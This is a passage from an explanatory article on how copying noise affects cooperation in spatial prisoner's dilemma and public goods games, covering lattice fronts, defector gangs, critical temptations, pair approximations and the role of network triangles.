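At K = 0.01 players hardly ever make a mistake, and this works against the cooperators. The defector at the step copies the cooperator who earns 3, nearly 1 more than itself. The cooperator at the step copies the defector who earns 2.06, only 0.06 more than itself. Error-free copying depends only on who earned more, so the small advantage has the same effect as the large one, and the step moves back as often as it moves forward.

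At K = 0.2, the comparison of 2 with 2.06 is close to 50-50, while the comparison of 2.06 with 3 still favors the higher payoff 99 times in 100. Moderate noise makes small payoff differences matter little but leaves large ones decisive, which helps the cooperators at this step because their advantage is large and the defectors' is small. At K = 1.2, large differences also begin to matter less, and the balance falls.

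Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, added up Fermi probabilities in a similar way for a straight and a ragged boundary. They counted only the switches from defection to cooperation, because they were comparing two versions of the copying rule. Their explanation of why moderate noise helps also depends on who earns most at the boundary. Cooperators there earn more on average, but the highest single payoff goes to a defector with three cooperating neighbours. Error-free copying favours that defector, while under very noisy copying the cooperators' higher average gives them almost no advantage.

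Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki describe a related effect in *Cooperation in noisy case*. On random networks with four neighbours per player and almost no triangles of mutual neighbours, occasional "irrational" copying of a cooperator enlarges the connected groups of cooperators.

### What the step leaves out

The calculation covers a single configuration, so it proves nothing about the whole grid. It gives a best noise level somewhat below the K of about 0.32 at which Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators tolerate the highest temptation. It also greatly overestimates how much temptation cooperators can withstand. At K = 0.4, the calculated balance favours cooperators up to about b = 1.28, but in the simulations that Szabó and Fáth report, cooperators on this lattice die out above b = 1.073.

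A gap one player wide hurts cooperators. Suppose steps close in on a stretch of defectors from both sides until only one defector is left in the row. That defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, or 3.09, while the cooperators beside it earn 2 and the one beneath it earns 3.

At K = 0.01 the gap almost never closes, because the defector earns more than any of its neighbours. Any of the three neighbouring cooperators that picks the defector for comparison copies it. If the cooperator below does so, defection spreads to the next row.

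Noise also makes the outcome of this comparison uncertain. At K = 0.2, the defector in the gap copies the cooperator beneath it 39% of the time when it draws that cooperator, and the cooperator copies the defector 61% of the time when it draws the defector. The cooperators beside the gap still copy the defector almost every time they draw it, because their payoffs are 1.09 lower. A gap therefore remains a weak point at any K, but with noise it can close, and the cooperator beneath it has a fair chance of continuing to cooperate.

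The gap becomes more dangerous as b rises, because the margin between 3b and 3 grows from 0.09 at b = 1.03 to 0.6 at b = 1.2, which is no longer a near-tie at moderate noise. Only simulations or much larger calculations can determine how often gaps form and how fast the damage spreads compared with the gains at steps, because both depend on the whole arrangement of the front.

### Defectors that wander

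Like fronts, isolated defectors can be an obstacle to cooperation. When all players update at once and copy without error, a single defector among cooperators can stay in the same place forever, sometimes repeatedly growing into a cluster and shrinking back. If players instead update one at a time, with some noise in whom they copy, these defectors start to move.

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, described a single defector on a grid where each player plays against its four neighbours and, as in Nowak and May's original model, against itself. The defector earns 4b. Each cooperator next to it earns 4, from three cooperating neighbours and itself, and the cooperators further away earn 5.

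Under the imitate-the-best rule, the cooperators next to a lone defector keep cooperating if b is below 5/4, because the highest payoff among their neighbours is the 5 earned by a cooperator. If b is between 5/4 and 4/3, they copy the defector and switch back in the next generation. The original defector stays in place in both cases, and the number of defectors left depends on the starting grid.

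Under the Fermi rule, a neighbouring cooperator who draws the defector compares its own payoff of 4 with the defector's 4b and will probably copy it. The two defectors are now neighbours, so each exploits only three cooperators and earns 3b. The cooperators around them still earn 4, so if b is below 4/3 they do better than the defectors, and one of the two defectors soon switches to cooperation. If the original defector switches, the defector has in effect moved by one place, whereas if the newer one does, the lattice returns to its earlier state.

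When this happens many times, a small group of defectors wanders across the grid at random. Szabó and Tőke call such groups gangs. When two gangs collide, they may merge into one. Copying errors can also make a gang split in two or disappear.

Random timing and the random choice of a neighbour are enough to make a defector wander, even at K = 0. But removing the last defector depends on K, because a lone defector earns more than any of its neighbours and becomes a cooperator only by mistakenly copying one of them. At b = 1.2 the payoff gap is 0.8, and the probability of that mistake in each comparison is about 0.0003 at K = 0.1 and 0.17 at K = 0.5.

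Defectors die out if their gangs merge and vanish faster than they split. At K = 0.5, defectors died out whenever b was below about 1.27, whatever the starting arrangement. Error-free copying would have left isolated defectors scattered over the grid.

This depends on players also playing against themselves. Without that game, the cooperators around a pair of defectors earn 3 instead of 4. Each defector earns 3b, which is more than 3 for any b above 1, so the pair no longer loses. For the grid with eight neighbours, Szabó and Fáth report that single defectors wander when b is between 7/8 and 1, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma.

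Noise still slows defectors down in the simplified game. At b = 1.03 on the four-neighbour grid, each defector in a pair earns 3.09 and each of the six cooperators around the pair earns 3, which is another near-tie. Under the Fermi rule, the pair is exp(0.09/K) times as likely to gain a member as to lose one, or about 8,000 times at K = 0.01, 2.5 times at K = 0.1 and 1.25 times at K = 0.4. With moderate noise, small groups of defectors therefore often shrink before they can spread, although they still grow on average.

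Cooperators behave similarly when they are rare. Szabó and Tőke saw that, near the temptation at which cooperators die out, they formed scattered colonies that moved, changed shape, merged, divided and sometimes disappeared. A moving colony may meet another, which improves the chances of both, whereas a rectangle of cooperators frozen under the imitate-the-best rule is safe but never meets another colony.

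### When moving fronts favour defectors

The same disorder can take away cooperators' main advantage on the grid with eight neighbours, the straight front, because noisy copying one player at a time makes fronts irregular. In Szabó and Fáth's comparison using the simplified game, cooperation survived only up to a lower temptation with noisy asynchronous copying at K = 0.03 than with synchronous error-free copying.

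When players also play against themselves, cooperators survive up to a temptation to defect of b = 2 under the imitate-the-best rule. Under the Fermi rule, Szabó and Tőke found that cooperators died out at a b below 1.4 at each of the three noise levels tested, K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The fronts did not freeze in these simulations, but above the b at which cooperators died out, they moved in the defectors' favour.

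## How much noise is best for cooperation on a square lattice?

Noise in copying can help cooperators only if players have fixed neighbours. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, cooperators decline at any K, though more slowly when K is higher. In the simplified game with four partners, once few cooperators are left, their share after t generations is about K/(2(b − 1)t), so tripling K triples the time they take to fall to a given share. At b = 1.05 and K = 0.4, their share is about 4% after 100 generations and 0.4% after 1,000.

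The result depends on players copying each other. Szabó and Fáth contrast copying with smoothed best response, in which a player works out what each strategy would earn against the current population and picks one with a Fermi probability, even if nobody else uses it. The long-run share of cooperators then rises from 0 at K = 0 towards one half at very large K. For b = 1.05 and four partners, it is about 34% at K = 0.1 and 44% at K = 0.4. Cooperation survives because players keep choosing it by mistake, so the rule is more like random switching than noisy copying.

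### The peak near K = 0.32

On the square lattice, by contrast, an intermediate amount of noise is best for cooperation. In 2005, Szabó and colleagues simulated the simplified game with four neighbours, the Fermi rule and asynchronous updating. For many values of K, they found the critical temptation, the value of b above which cooperators die out. It was highest at a K of about 0.32 and fell to 1 as K approached 0 and as K became very large. At b = 1, defecting against a cooperator gives no higher payoff than cooperating, so a critical temptation of 1 means that cooperators cannot withstand any temptation.

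At a fixed b, cooperators therefore die out when K is low, survive when K is intermediate, and die out again when K is high. Szabó and Fáth report that for b = 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.0841 and 1.151. At the lower limit, a player copies a neighbour who earns 0.03 more 59% of the time and a neighbour who earns 1 more almost always. At the upper limit, these probabilities are 51% and 70%. The limits agree with the calculation for a step in a front.

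The best noise level can mean either the K at which cooperators withstand the highest temptation, which is 0.32, or the K at which the largest share of players cooperate for a given b below that maximum. Szolnoki and colleagues found that the K that maximizes the share of cooperators shifts with b. The average payoff peaks at almost the same K as the share of cooperators.

The same kind of optimum appears in a public goods game, in which group members contribute to a common pot that is multiplied by a factor r and split equally. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports that the lowest r at which cooperation survives on the square lattice is about 4.3, reached when the noise is about 0.25 relative to the contribution. The paper also explains why noise can help. With very little noise, cooperators on this lattice die out when r is below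 the group size, so adding noise there cannot hurt them. When r is above the group size, they take over, so adding noise cannot help them.

In the simplified game, which strategy noise helps depends on whether b is below or above 1. When b is below 1, defecting against a cooperator gives a lower payoff than cooperating with it. The game is then a stag hunt, in which matching the other player's strategy is always at least as good as not matching it. With very little noise, cooperators take over the lattice. Moderate noise lets defectors survive, and Szolnoki and colleagues found them down to b = 0.940. Above b = 1, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, moderate noise keeps cooperators alive up to b = 1.078. In both games, it preserves a minority that would otherwise disappear.

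Removing noise completely has a different effect from making it very small. At K = 0, a player never copies a neighbour who earns less. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b and its neighbours earn 3, so it can never disappear if b is above 3/4. Coexistence also starts at this value in the K = 0 simulations in Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*. With even the smallest amount of noise, the defector will eventually copy a lower-earning neighbour, and defectors die out for any b up to nearly 1.

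### A narrow window

These effects occur only at very small temptations. At K = 0.4, cooperators die out above b = 1.0728, and even at the K most favorable to them they cannot survive above 1.078. At that limit, a defector earns less than 8% more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. Lattice studies usually vary b from 1 to 2, so noisy copying protects cooperators in about a thirteenth of that range. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment with students, a defector earned a third more from a cooperator than another cooperator did, and two defectors also earned something from each other.

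Other update rules can sustain cooperation at higher b than the Fermi rule can, even at its best noise level. On the same four-neighbour grid, a shifting mixture of cooperators and defectors persists up to b = 1.5 when all players update at once and copy their best neighbour without error. When players instead update one at a time, each comparing their payoff with that of one random neighbour, cooperators survive only up to a much lower b, and the best noise level recovers only a small part of the loss.

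Noise promotes cooperation compared with the same rule at K close to 0, but not compared with imitate-the-best.

### How cooperators die out

Cooperators decline gradually as the temptation b rises towards its critical value. The lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* distinguish three successive kinds of coexistence: solitary defectors among cooperators, then about equal numbers of both, and finally scattered colonies of cooperators among defectors. Cooperators die out when these colonies disappear faster than they split.

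Physicists call this kind of extinction directed percolation. The name covers a large class of processes in which something spreads only by contact and cannot come back once it has gone. The simplest is the contact process, which Harris proposed in 1974 as a toy model of an epidemic. Each site on a lattice is healthy or infected. Infected sites infect their neighbours at some rate and recover at a rate of 1. If the infection rate is below a critical value, the epidemic dies out. The all-healthy state is called absorbing because the process cannot leave it.

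In the lattice game, cooperation corresponds to the infection, and raising b has the same effect as lowering the infection rate. Where defectors are rare, defection corresponds to the infection instead. As the noise K increases at b = 1.03, cooperators appear at K = 0.0841 and vanish at K = 1.151. Both transitions belong to this class, although the noise is more than thirteen times as strong at the second.

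What unites the class is a set of numbers that do not depend on the details of the process. Close to the critical temptation, the share of cooperators is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.58. Szabó and Fáth also list the powers for two other quantities, the distance over which players' strategies are correlated and the time the system needs to settle. If b moves ten times closer to its critical value, then

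- the share of cooperators falls by a factor of about 3.8,
- the correlated distance grows by a factor of about 5.4,
- the settling time grows by a factor of about 20.

A simulation near the limit therefore needs a much larger grid and a much longer run, which is why Szabó and colleagues used lattices of up to 2,000 by 2,000 players there. Szabó and Fáth (2007) wrote that an accurate result with 1% cooperators could take up to several weeks to compute on a PC. A small or short simulation can easily give the wrong critical temptation, and because the whole window is less than 0.08 wide, a small error in b is large relative to the effect.

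Several measurements support the classification. For the extinction of cooperators, Szabó and Tőke found power-law exponents of 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. For the extinction of defectors, they saw no clear power law at K = 0.1. They attributed this to how defector gangs move, split and vanish at low noise, at rates that depend on b in a strongly nonlinear way. At K = 0.5, they did find a power law, with an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05.

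Santos and colleagues extended the test to K = 10, and to K = 100 for players who also play against themselves. At high noise, they could not get close enough to the critical point to fit the power directly, so they followed the decline over time at the critical point, where directed percolation implies that the share falls as time to the power −0.45. Their results are close to this value. They also give powers for the remaining distance at high noise, but these are weaker evidence because the team chose them to make curves for different b coincide, which assumes the scaling law it was testing.

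### Calculating the critical temptation

The crudest way to calculate the critical temptation is the equation for a well-mixed population, which ignores who is next to whom and gives 1 at every K. The pair approximation is a better method that solves for how often two neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors, or one of each.

A single act of copying involves eight players, because the two players who compare payoffs each have three other neighbours. Pair frequencies do not say how often each arrangement of eight players occurs, so the method estimates it. For three players in a row, the estimate is

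p(1,2,3) ≈ p(1,2) × p(2,3) / p(2)

which treats the outer two as unrelated once the strategy of the middle one is known. The estimate for eight players applies the same idea to each of the six outer players.

The pair approximation allows cooperators to cluster, so it can describe how they survive when the temptation b is above 1. But it greatly overestimates how much temptation they can withstand. As the noise K approaches 0, the critical temptation goes to 2 in the pair approximation but to 1 in the simulations.

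The figure of 2 follows from the estimate. When cooperators are rare, most defectors on the grid touch none, so in the pair approximation a defector next to one cooperator has almost no chance of touching a second. The defector therefore earns b, while the cooperator earns k, the number of cooperators among its other three neighbours. With hardly any noise, only the order of the two payoffs matters. For every b between 1 and 2, the cooperator earns more if k is at least 2, so changing b within this range makes no difference.

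Whether cooperators spread then depends on q, the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. In the pair equations, q settles at about 0.60. The chance that at least two of three neighbours cooperate is then 0.65, so cooperators win about two comparisons in three and spread. When b is above 2, all three neighbours have to cooperate for a cooperator to win. The clusters then fall apart, q sinks to 0 and cooperators die out, so the limit on b is exactly 2.

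The mistake is in the defector's payoff. A cooperator who starts defecting inside a colony still has two or three cooperating neighbours and earns 2b or 3b, which can exceed the payoff of a cooperator with k = 2 or 3 at any b above 1. Such defectors appear at the steps and gaps where fronts of cooperators falter. The pair approximation does not distinguish them, because it averages them with all the defectors who have no cooperating neighbours.

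Blocks of players preserve some of this information. In a two-by-two block, for example, two cooperators can touch the same defector. Using two-by-two and three-by-three blocks, Szabó and colleagues obtained the right pattern, with a critical temptation of 1 at both extremes of K and a peak in between. At K = 0.4, the three-by-three blocks give a critical temptation of 1.0661, compared with 1.0728 in the simulations.

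How cooperators die out is harder to predict correctly. At K = 0.4, the calculation with two-by-two blocks predicts that their share drops suddenly from a substantial level to zero, while the one with three-by-three blocks predicts a gradual, linear decline. Neither gives the exponent of 0.58. Szabó and Fáth point out that no finite block can, because correlations near the critical point extend beyond a block of any size.

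The cluster size needed depends on the network and grows as noise falls. Vukov and colleagues applied the method to random networks in which each player has four neighbours and short loops are very rare. As K approached 0, clusters of two, five and eight players all gave a critical temptation that was too high, and only clusters of eleven brought it down to 1. Because these networks have so few short loops, neglecting loops cannot fully explain these errors. At low noise, a cooperator's fate depends on players several steps away.

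### When players also play against themselves

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Szabó and Tőke (1998), who use the same four-neighbour grid and Fermi rule but have players also play against themselves. With self-play, cooperators survive up to b = 1.8472 at K = 0.1 and up to 1.6644 at K = 0.5. Applying these figures to the simplified game without self-play would make cooperators look more than ten times as resistant to temptation as they are.

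The confusion occurs even in specialist work. Santos and colleagues simulated both versions and drew both phase diagrams, but they describe the 1998 model as one without self-play. Their own results and those of the two earlier studies give the following ranges of b in which both strategies survive:

| K | Without self-play | With self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.952 to 1.073 | – |
| 0.5 | – | 1.269 to 1.664 |
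| 1 | 0.977 to 1.035 | 1.311 to 1.631 |
| 10 | 0.998 to 1.002 | – |
| 100 | – | 1.462 to 1.540 |

Only cooperators remain below each range, and only defectors remain above it. At K = 1 the two ranges do not overlap, and a temptation of 1.2 eliminates cooperators in one model and defectors in the other.

The extra 1 that a cooperator earns from self-play would let cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. With four partners and a share ρ of cooperators, a cooperator earns 1 + 4ρ and a defector 4bρ, so cooperators earn more when they are rare. For b above 5/4, their share settles at 1/(4(b − 1)), which is one half at b = 1.5 and a quarter at b = 2, whatever the value of K. On the lattice, however, cooperators die out if b is high enough, because each cooperator compares itself with the same defectors who exploit it.

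With self-play, there is also no best noise level above zero. Santos and colleagues found that the critical temptation is 2 at K = 0 and falls steadily towards 3/2 as K grows. Without self-play, the critical temptation peaks at a noise level above zero and falls to 1 at high noise. The high-noise limits, 3/2 and 1, are the values of b at which cooperators and defectors earn the same in an unclustered population that is half cooperators. This suggests that clustering has little effect once copying is nearly random.

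At low noise, the model with self-play still partly resembles error-free copying. At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke found that the share of cooperators fell in steps as b increased, with sharp drops at the break points 4/3 and 3/2. The steps were sharper at lower K, and the curve was smooth at K = 0.5.

### Do players find the useful level?

So far, the modeller has chosen K, and it has been the same for every player. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), three of the physicists behind the 2005 phase diagram, asked what happens if players can copy each other's noise level as well as their strategy. They published a short first account, *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, and Szolnoki and colleagues published a longer one the same year.

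In their model, each player starts with a random strategy and its own noise level K, drawn from a set of 2 to 200 values. The computer picks two neighbours, and the first copies the second's strategy with the Fermi probability, which depends on their payoffs and the first player's K. In a separate draw with the same probability, the first copies the second's K, so noise levels can spread even between players with the same strategy.

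One noise level always took over. In a run at b = 1.05 with a million players and five values of K, this took about 1,000 generations, and the noisiest players disappeared first. The K that took over was the available value closest to what Szolnoki and colleagues call K*. K* depends on b, but on large enough grids it does not depend on the starting arrangement.

As a shortcut to locating K* precisely, they put only two slightly different values of K on a small grid, for example 40 by 40 players, and repeated the run about 2,000 times to see which value won more often. K* lay above the pair if the larger K won more often and below it if the smaller one did. Changing the grid size or the gap between the two values affected how often the more successful value won, but not K*.

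For the prisoner's dilemma, K* was close to, but always slightly below, the noise level at which cooperation is most common when everyone has the same K. Players who copy whoever earns more thus bring the population close to the level that is best for all of them, without aiming for it. A likely reason is that a noise level can spread only through players who earn something. Where K is too high or too low, cooperators disappear locally and everyone earns 0, so neighbours with higher payoffs rarely copy players there. Szabó and colleagues suggest that spatial fluctuations may explain why K* is slightly lower, but they did not test this.

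When b is below 1, selection again leads to a single noise level, the lowest K at which defectors can still survive. Nearly everyone cooperates at this K.

The mechanism works only while cooperators survive. In one run at b = 1.05, Szolnoki and colleagues started with three values of K, all at levels where cooperators cannot last, and cooperators died out after 2,600 generations. Every player then earned 0, so players copied each other's K half the time regardless of its value. This is the voter model, in which voters adopt the opinion of a random neighbour. Patches of equal K grow very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time, until one value takes over by chance. A K held by 30% of players when the last cooperator dies has a 30% chance of taking over. The same happens when some starting values are below the range where cooperators survive and the rest are above it.

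Random strategy switching can keep selection between noise levels going by occasionally producing new cooperators, which create the payoff differences that selection needs. Szolnoki and colleagues set b = 1.1, just above the highest temptation that cooperators can withstand at any K, and let players switch strategy at random with a probability of 2%. Ten noise levels between 0.05 and 0.5 competed on a grid of a million players, and a K of about 0.25 took over. The takeover lasts longer when switching is rarer, and without switching the favoured K has no advantage once cooperators have died out.

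In preliminary simulations, Szolnoki and colleagues also let players copy each other's temptation b. The population first moved to the lowest b available and then settled on a noise level. If players can choose the game as well as the copying rule, they end up in a game where cooperation is easier, and the question of how much noise the prisoner's dilemma needs may not arise.

Without a lattice, selection usually pushes noise in the other direction. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) studied a well-mixed population in which players meet in pairs. In each pair, one player at a time considers its other strategy and switches with a Fermi probability based on the payoff it would get. Each player has its own sensitivity to payoffs, which corresponds to 1/K. The average payoff over many such rounds determines which players reproduce, and offspring inherit their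 parent's sensitivity with small changes.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity grew without limit, so noise shrank towards zero. A more precise learner defects more often and earns more than a noisier partner, but as everyone becomes more precise, mutual defection spreads and average payoffs fall. Noise survived only in games where a player gains little by cheating a cooperator compared with what it loses by being cheated. The simplified lattice game doesn't meet this condition, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as a defector who meets another defector. The useful noise level on the square lattice therefore seems to come from the lattice, where a precise defector soon runs out of neighbours to exploit.

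The two approaches also differ in timing, which Couto and colleagues consider the most important difference. In the 2009 simulations, strategies and noise levels change at the same pace, so players do not keep a noise level long enough to show whether precise learners outperform noisy ones. Szolnoki and colleagues slowed down one of the two copying steps and found the same K*, which partly answers the objection. Even then, a player could give up its noise level after a single comparison of payoffs. In Couto and colleagues' own method, long-run payoffs determine which noise levels spread, and they name networks and other structured populations as a next step for it.

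## Why does the shape of the network change the answer?

On the square lattice, cooperators withstand the most temptation at a noise level near K = 0.32, and they die out when there is almost no noise. Szabó and colleagues ran the same game with the Fermi rule on the kagome lattice, where each player also has four neighbours. There the critical temptation is highest, at 3/2, when there is no noise, and it falls towards 1 as K rises.

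The kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch at their corners, with hexagonal gaps between them. Every player belongs to two triangles, and its four neighbours are the other members of those triangles. The two neighbours in each triangle are also linked to each other, so two of the six possible pairs of neighbours are linked. The share of linked pairs, called the clustering coefficient, is therefore 1/3. On the square lattice it is 0, because none of a player's neighbours are linked to each other.

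### How a triangle of cooperators grows

Vukov and colleagues explain the kagome result with a single triangle of cooperators among defectors, at a K close to 0. Each cooperator earns 2, because two of its four neighbours cooperate. Call one of them X, and call the two defectors in its other triangle Y and Z. Y and Z each have only one cooperating neighbour, so they earn b. If Y happens to compare itself with X, it copies X, because 2 is more than b. If Z then copies X too, X, Y and Z form a new triangle of cooperators.

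| Player | At the start | After Y converts | After Z converts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | b | 1 | 2 |
| Z | b | 2b | 2 |

The middle stage is unstable. Y earns only 1, and its three defecting neighbours all earn more, so Y will probably return to defection when it next revises. But Z neighbours both X and Y and earns 2b by exploiting them. X now earns 3, so if b is below 3/2, Z copies X when it draws X. Y draws a defector three times in four and Z draws X one time in four, so Z converts before Y returns to defection in about one attempt in four. A failed attempt leaves the original triangle intact, so another attempt can follow. If b is above 3/2, Z earns more than X, and X may copy Z, which breaks the triangle.

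The same sequence fails on the square lattice. Take a block of four cooperators and two defectors beside it:

```
C   W | Z
C   X | Y
```

Y copies X, as before, and X's payoff rises from 2 to 3. Z again exploits two cooperators and earns 2b. But X is not Z's neighbour on the square lattice. Z's only neighbour in the block is W, who still earns 2, which is less than 2b for any b above 1. Without noise, Z keeps defecting and W may copy it. With b = 1.03 and moderate noise, Z copies W with probability close to one half when it compares their payoffs, so the row has a fair chance of filling with cooperators. Cooperators on the square lattice need noise to spread because they narrowly lose this comparison. On the kagome lattice they win the corresponding comparison, 3 against 2b, by a wide margin, and noise mostly breaks up triangles that would otherwise hold.

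### What stops the growth

Cooperators don't take over the kagome lattice because triangles of cooperators stop spreading where two growing branches come close together. Suppose Z's other triangle contains a cooperator from another branch. When Y converts, Z has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, which is more than X's 3. Z then has no reason to convert, and X may copy Z. Six triangles form a ring around each hexagonal gap, so even branches that grow from a single triangle eventually meet.

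Wu and Holme used this blocking to estimate the share of players who cooperate on the kagome lattice when there is hardly any noise. (They give each player six neighbours, but their calculation fits four.) Two triangles that share a player make a cluster of five cooperators, which survives if b is below 3/2 and no other cooperator is within two steps. The cluster has 8 nearest neighbours and 14 next-nearest ones. If two clusters share each next-nearest neighbour, each cluster takes up 5 + 8 + 7 = 20 places, so a quarter of the players cooperate. In simulations at K = 0.01, the share was 0.256 and stayed near that as b rose, until cooperation collapsed near b = 3/2.

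Blocking suggests that triangles would do better if they did not form short rings. Vukov and colleagues tested this on two kinds of random network, both with four neighbours per player. One is a random regular graph, in which triangles are very rare. The other is made of triangles linked at random. Every player belongs to two triangles, as on the kagome lattice, but large networks contain few short rings of triangles.

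Cooperation needs noise on the plain random network, as it does on the square lattice. The critical temptation peaks near K = 0.37 and falls to 1 at both extremes of K. On the random network of triangles, the critical temptation is highest without noise, and at low K this network supports cooperation better than any other network with four neighbours. A single tree of cooperating triangles would never block itself there, but a random start produces many trees that block each other.

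Above a K of about 0.4, the plain random network supports cooperation best of the group. Triangles of cooperators no longer hold together at such noise levels, so cooperators depend on mistaken conversions to spread, and loops of any length hinder this. Vukov and colleagues found the result surprising, because players were originally put on lattices so that cooperators could form compact colonies.

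### Which networks need noise

Based on the first of these results, Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperation can survive as noise approaches zero only if overlapping triangles span the network. Triangles overlap if they share at least one player, and they span the network if one can cross it by moving between overlapping triangles. The table lists the networks that Szabó and colleagues and Szabó and Fáth classified this way, all under the Fermi rule with one player revising at a time.

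| Network | Neighbours | Reported to have spanning triangles | Cooperators as K approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | no | die out |
| Square lattice | 4 | no | die out |
| Random regular graph | 4 | no | die out |
| Square lattice of four-player cliques | 4 | no | die out |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | no | die out |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | yes | survive |
| Random network of triangles | 4 | yes | survive |
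| Triangular lattice | 6 | yes | survive |
| Square lattice with diagonal neighbours | 8 | yes | survive |
| Body-centred cubic lattice | 8 | yes | survive |

The network of cliques suggests that the number of triangles matters less than whether they connect. A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and on this network each player has three neighbours in its own clique and one outside it. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, so it has more triangles around each player than the kagome lattice, yet its critical temptations are almost the same as those of the square lattice. The payoffs suggest why. In a clique of four cooperators, each earns 3, so a defector linked to one of them from outside copies that cooperator. It then earns only 1, while the three defectors in its own clique each earn b from it. None of these three is linked to the successful clique, so without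 noise they keep defecting, and the new cooperator soon defects again.

The body-centred cubic lattice does not fit its row because it has no triangles. A player's eight nearest neighbours sit at the corners of a cube around it, and no two of them are nearest neighbours of each other. Either the simulated lattice had additional links, or it is a counterexample to the conjecture. Szabó and colleagues described their results for this lattice and the other networks with more than four neighbours per player as preliminary.

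Roca and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied both T and S and tried several copying rules. Lattices gave clearly different results from random networks with the same number of neighbours only when the lattices had six or eight neighbours and high clustering. Lattices with four neighbours and no triangles made little difference. In their prisoner's dilemmas, the benefit to cooperation practically disappeared under rules other than imitate-the-best. The advantage of triangles at low noise is therefore probably confined to small temptations.

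### Triangles on a line

Overlapping triangles that span a network are not always enough to sustain cooperation at low noise. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, placed players on a chain where each is linked to the two nearest players on either side. Any three consecutive players form a triangle, so overlapping triangles run the whole length of the chain, but the critical temptation still falls to 1 as K approaches 0. They argue that this happens because fronts moving along a line cannot avoid each other, whereas in two dimensions a branch can grow around an obstacle.

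The chain also responds to noise in its own way. At b = 1.03, increasing K takes the population through four outcomes:

- only defectors, up to a K of about 0.079,
- a mixture of both strategies,
- only cooperators,
- only defectors again.

On the square lattice at the same b, cooperators survive at moderate noise but never eliminate the defectors. On the chain, when K is above about 0.15, the population switches directly from all cooperators to all defectors as b rises, with no mixture in between.

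The same study then added random shortcuts between distant players, following a construction by Newman and Watts, with at most one extra link per player. When the shortcuts numbered less than about 4% of the original links, the critical temptation still fell to 1 as noise approached zero. Above that level, cooperators survived without noise. The chain has two links per player, so 4% means eight shortcuts per 100 players, which give 16 of them an extra neighbour. The threshold is uncertain by about half its value because simulations at low K take a very long time to settle.

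### Where noise is unnecessary but still useful

The critical temptation is only one measure of how well cooperators do. Another is the share of cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues found that on the kagome lattice, this share is highest close to K = 0 when the temptation b is above 1.182. Below that value, the share has a second, higher peak at a moderate noise level, even though cooperators would survive without noise.

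The shape of the network affects what happens when players copy each other's noise levels as well as strategies. On the square lattice, the same noise level takes over regardless of the starting values. On the kagome lattice at b = 1.1, the result depends on them. If every player starts with a noise level K below 0.038, the population moves towards zero noise, and if all start above that value, it moves towards 0.212. When the starting values cover the whole range, 0.212 takes over.

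Wu and Holme found two peaks in cooperation as noise varied, on both the kagome lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours, but only at intermediate values of the temptation b. At lower b there was a single peak at moderate noise, and at higher b a single peak at zero noise. At noise K = 0.01, cooperators survive up to about b = 1.5 on the kagome lattice and 1.2 on the lattice with eight neighbours, but when b is small, the lattice with eight neighbours has the larger share of cooperators.

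### When payoffs come from groups

So far, payoffs have come from two-player games. In the public goods game, a whole group shares r times what its cooperators contribute, here 1 each. On a lattice, a group usually consists of a player and its neighbours, so it has five members on the square lattice. Each player there belongs to five groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and a cooperator contributes to all five.

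*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) compares the public goods game with its two-player version. With pairs on the square lattice, the smallest r at which cooperators survive is lowest at an intermediate K, as expected from the prisoner's dilemma. With groups of five, it keeps falling as K approaches 0, so no noise is best for cooperation. Moving from pairs to groups has the same effect on the honeycomb lattice, with groups of four, and on random regular graphs, with groups of five. On the triangular lattice, zero noise is already best for pairs, and playing in groups of seven changes only the values of r.

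One explanation is that players in the same group are linked even if they are not neighbours. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) count how many groups two players share. On the square lattice, a player shares two groups with each direct neighbour, two with each diagonal neighbour, and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. A diagonal neighbour therefore affects a player's payoff as much as a direct neighbour does, although diagonal neighbours cannot copy each other.

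In the two-player game, when Y joined the block of four cooperators, X's payoff rose but W's did not, so Z had no successful neighbour to copy. In the group game, Y and W share two groups, and W gains as much from Y's conversion as X does. W then earns 13r/5 − 5, from its own five contributions and two from each of the other four cooperators. Z contributes nothing and earns 7r/5. W earns more than Z if r is above 25/6, or about 4.2, and Z can then convert without any noise. According to Flores and colleagues, cooperators at the border of a larger cluster can advance once r is above about 3.6.

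In group games, the lattice still affects how many players cooperate and what cooperators need at the start to survive. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) concludes that group games make the differences between lattices irrelevant and that noise matters little, if at all. That is right about where the best noise level lies, but not about these two differences. With r at 80% of the group size and K = 0.001, Flores and colleagues found 54% cooperators on the square lattice and 22% on the kagome lattice. When only 10% of players cooperated at the start, cooperators died out on the square lattice but could survive on the kagome lattice. A cluster of one cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours is large enough for cooperation to spread on the kagome lattice, but the square lattice needs a larger cluster,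 which is rare when few players cooperate.

### When only a player's own group pays

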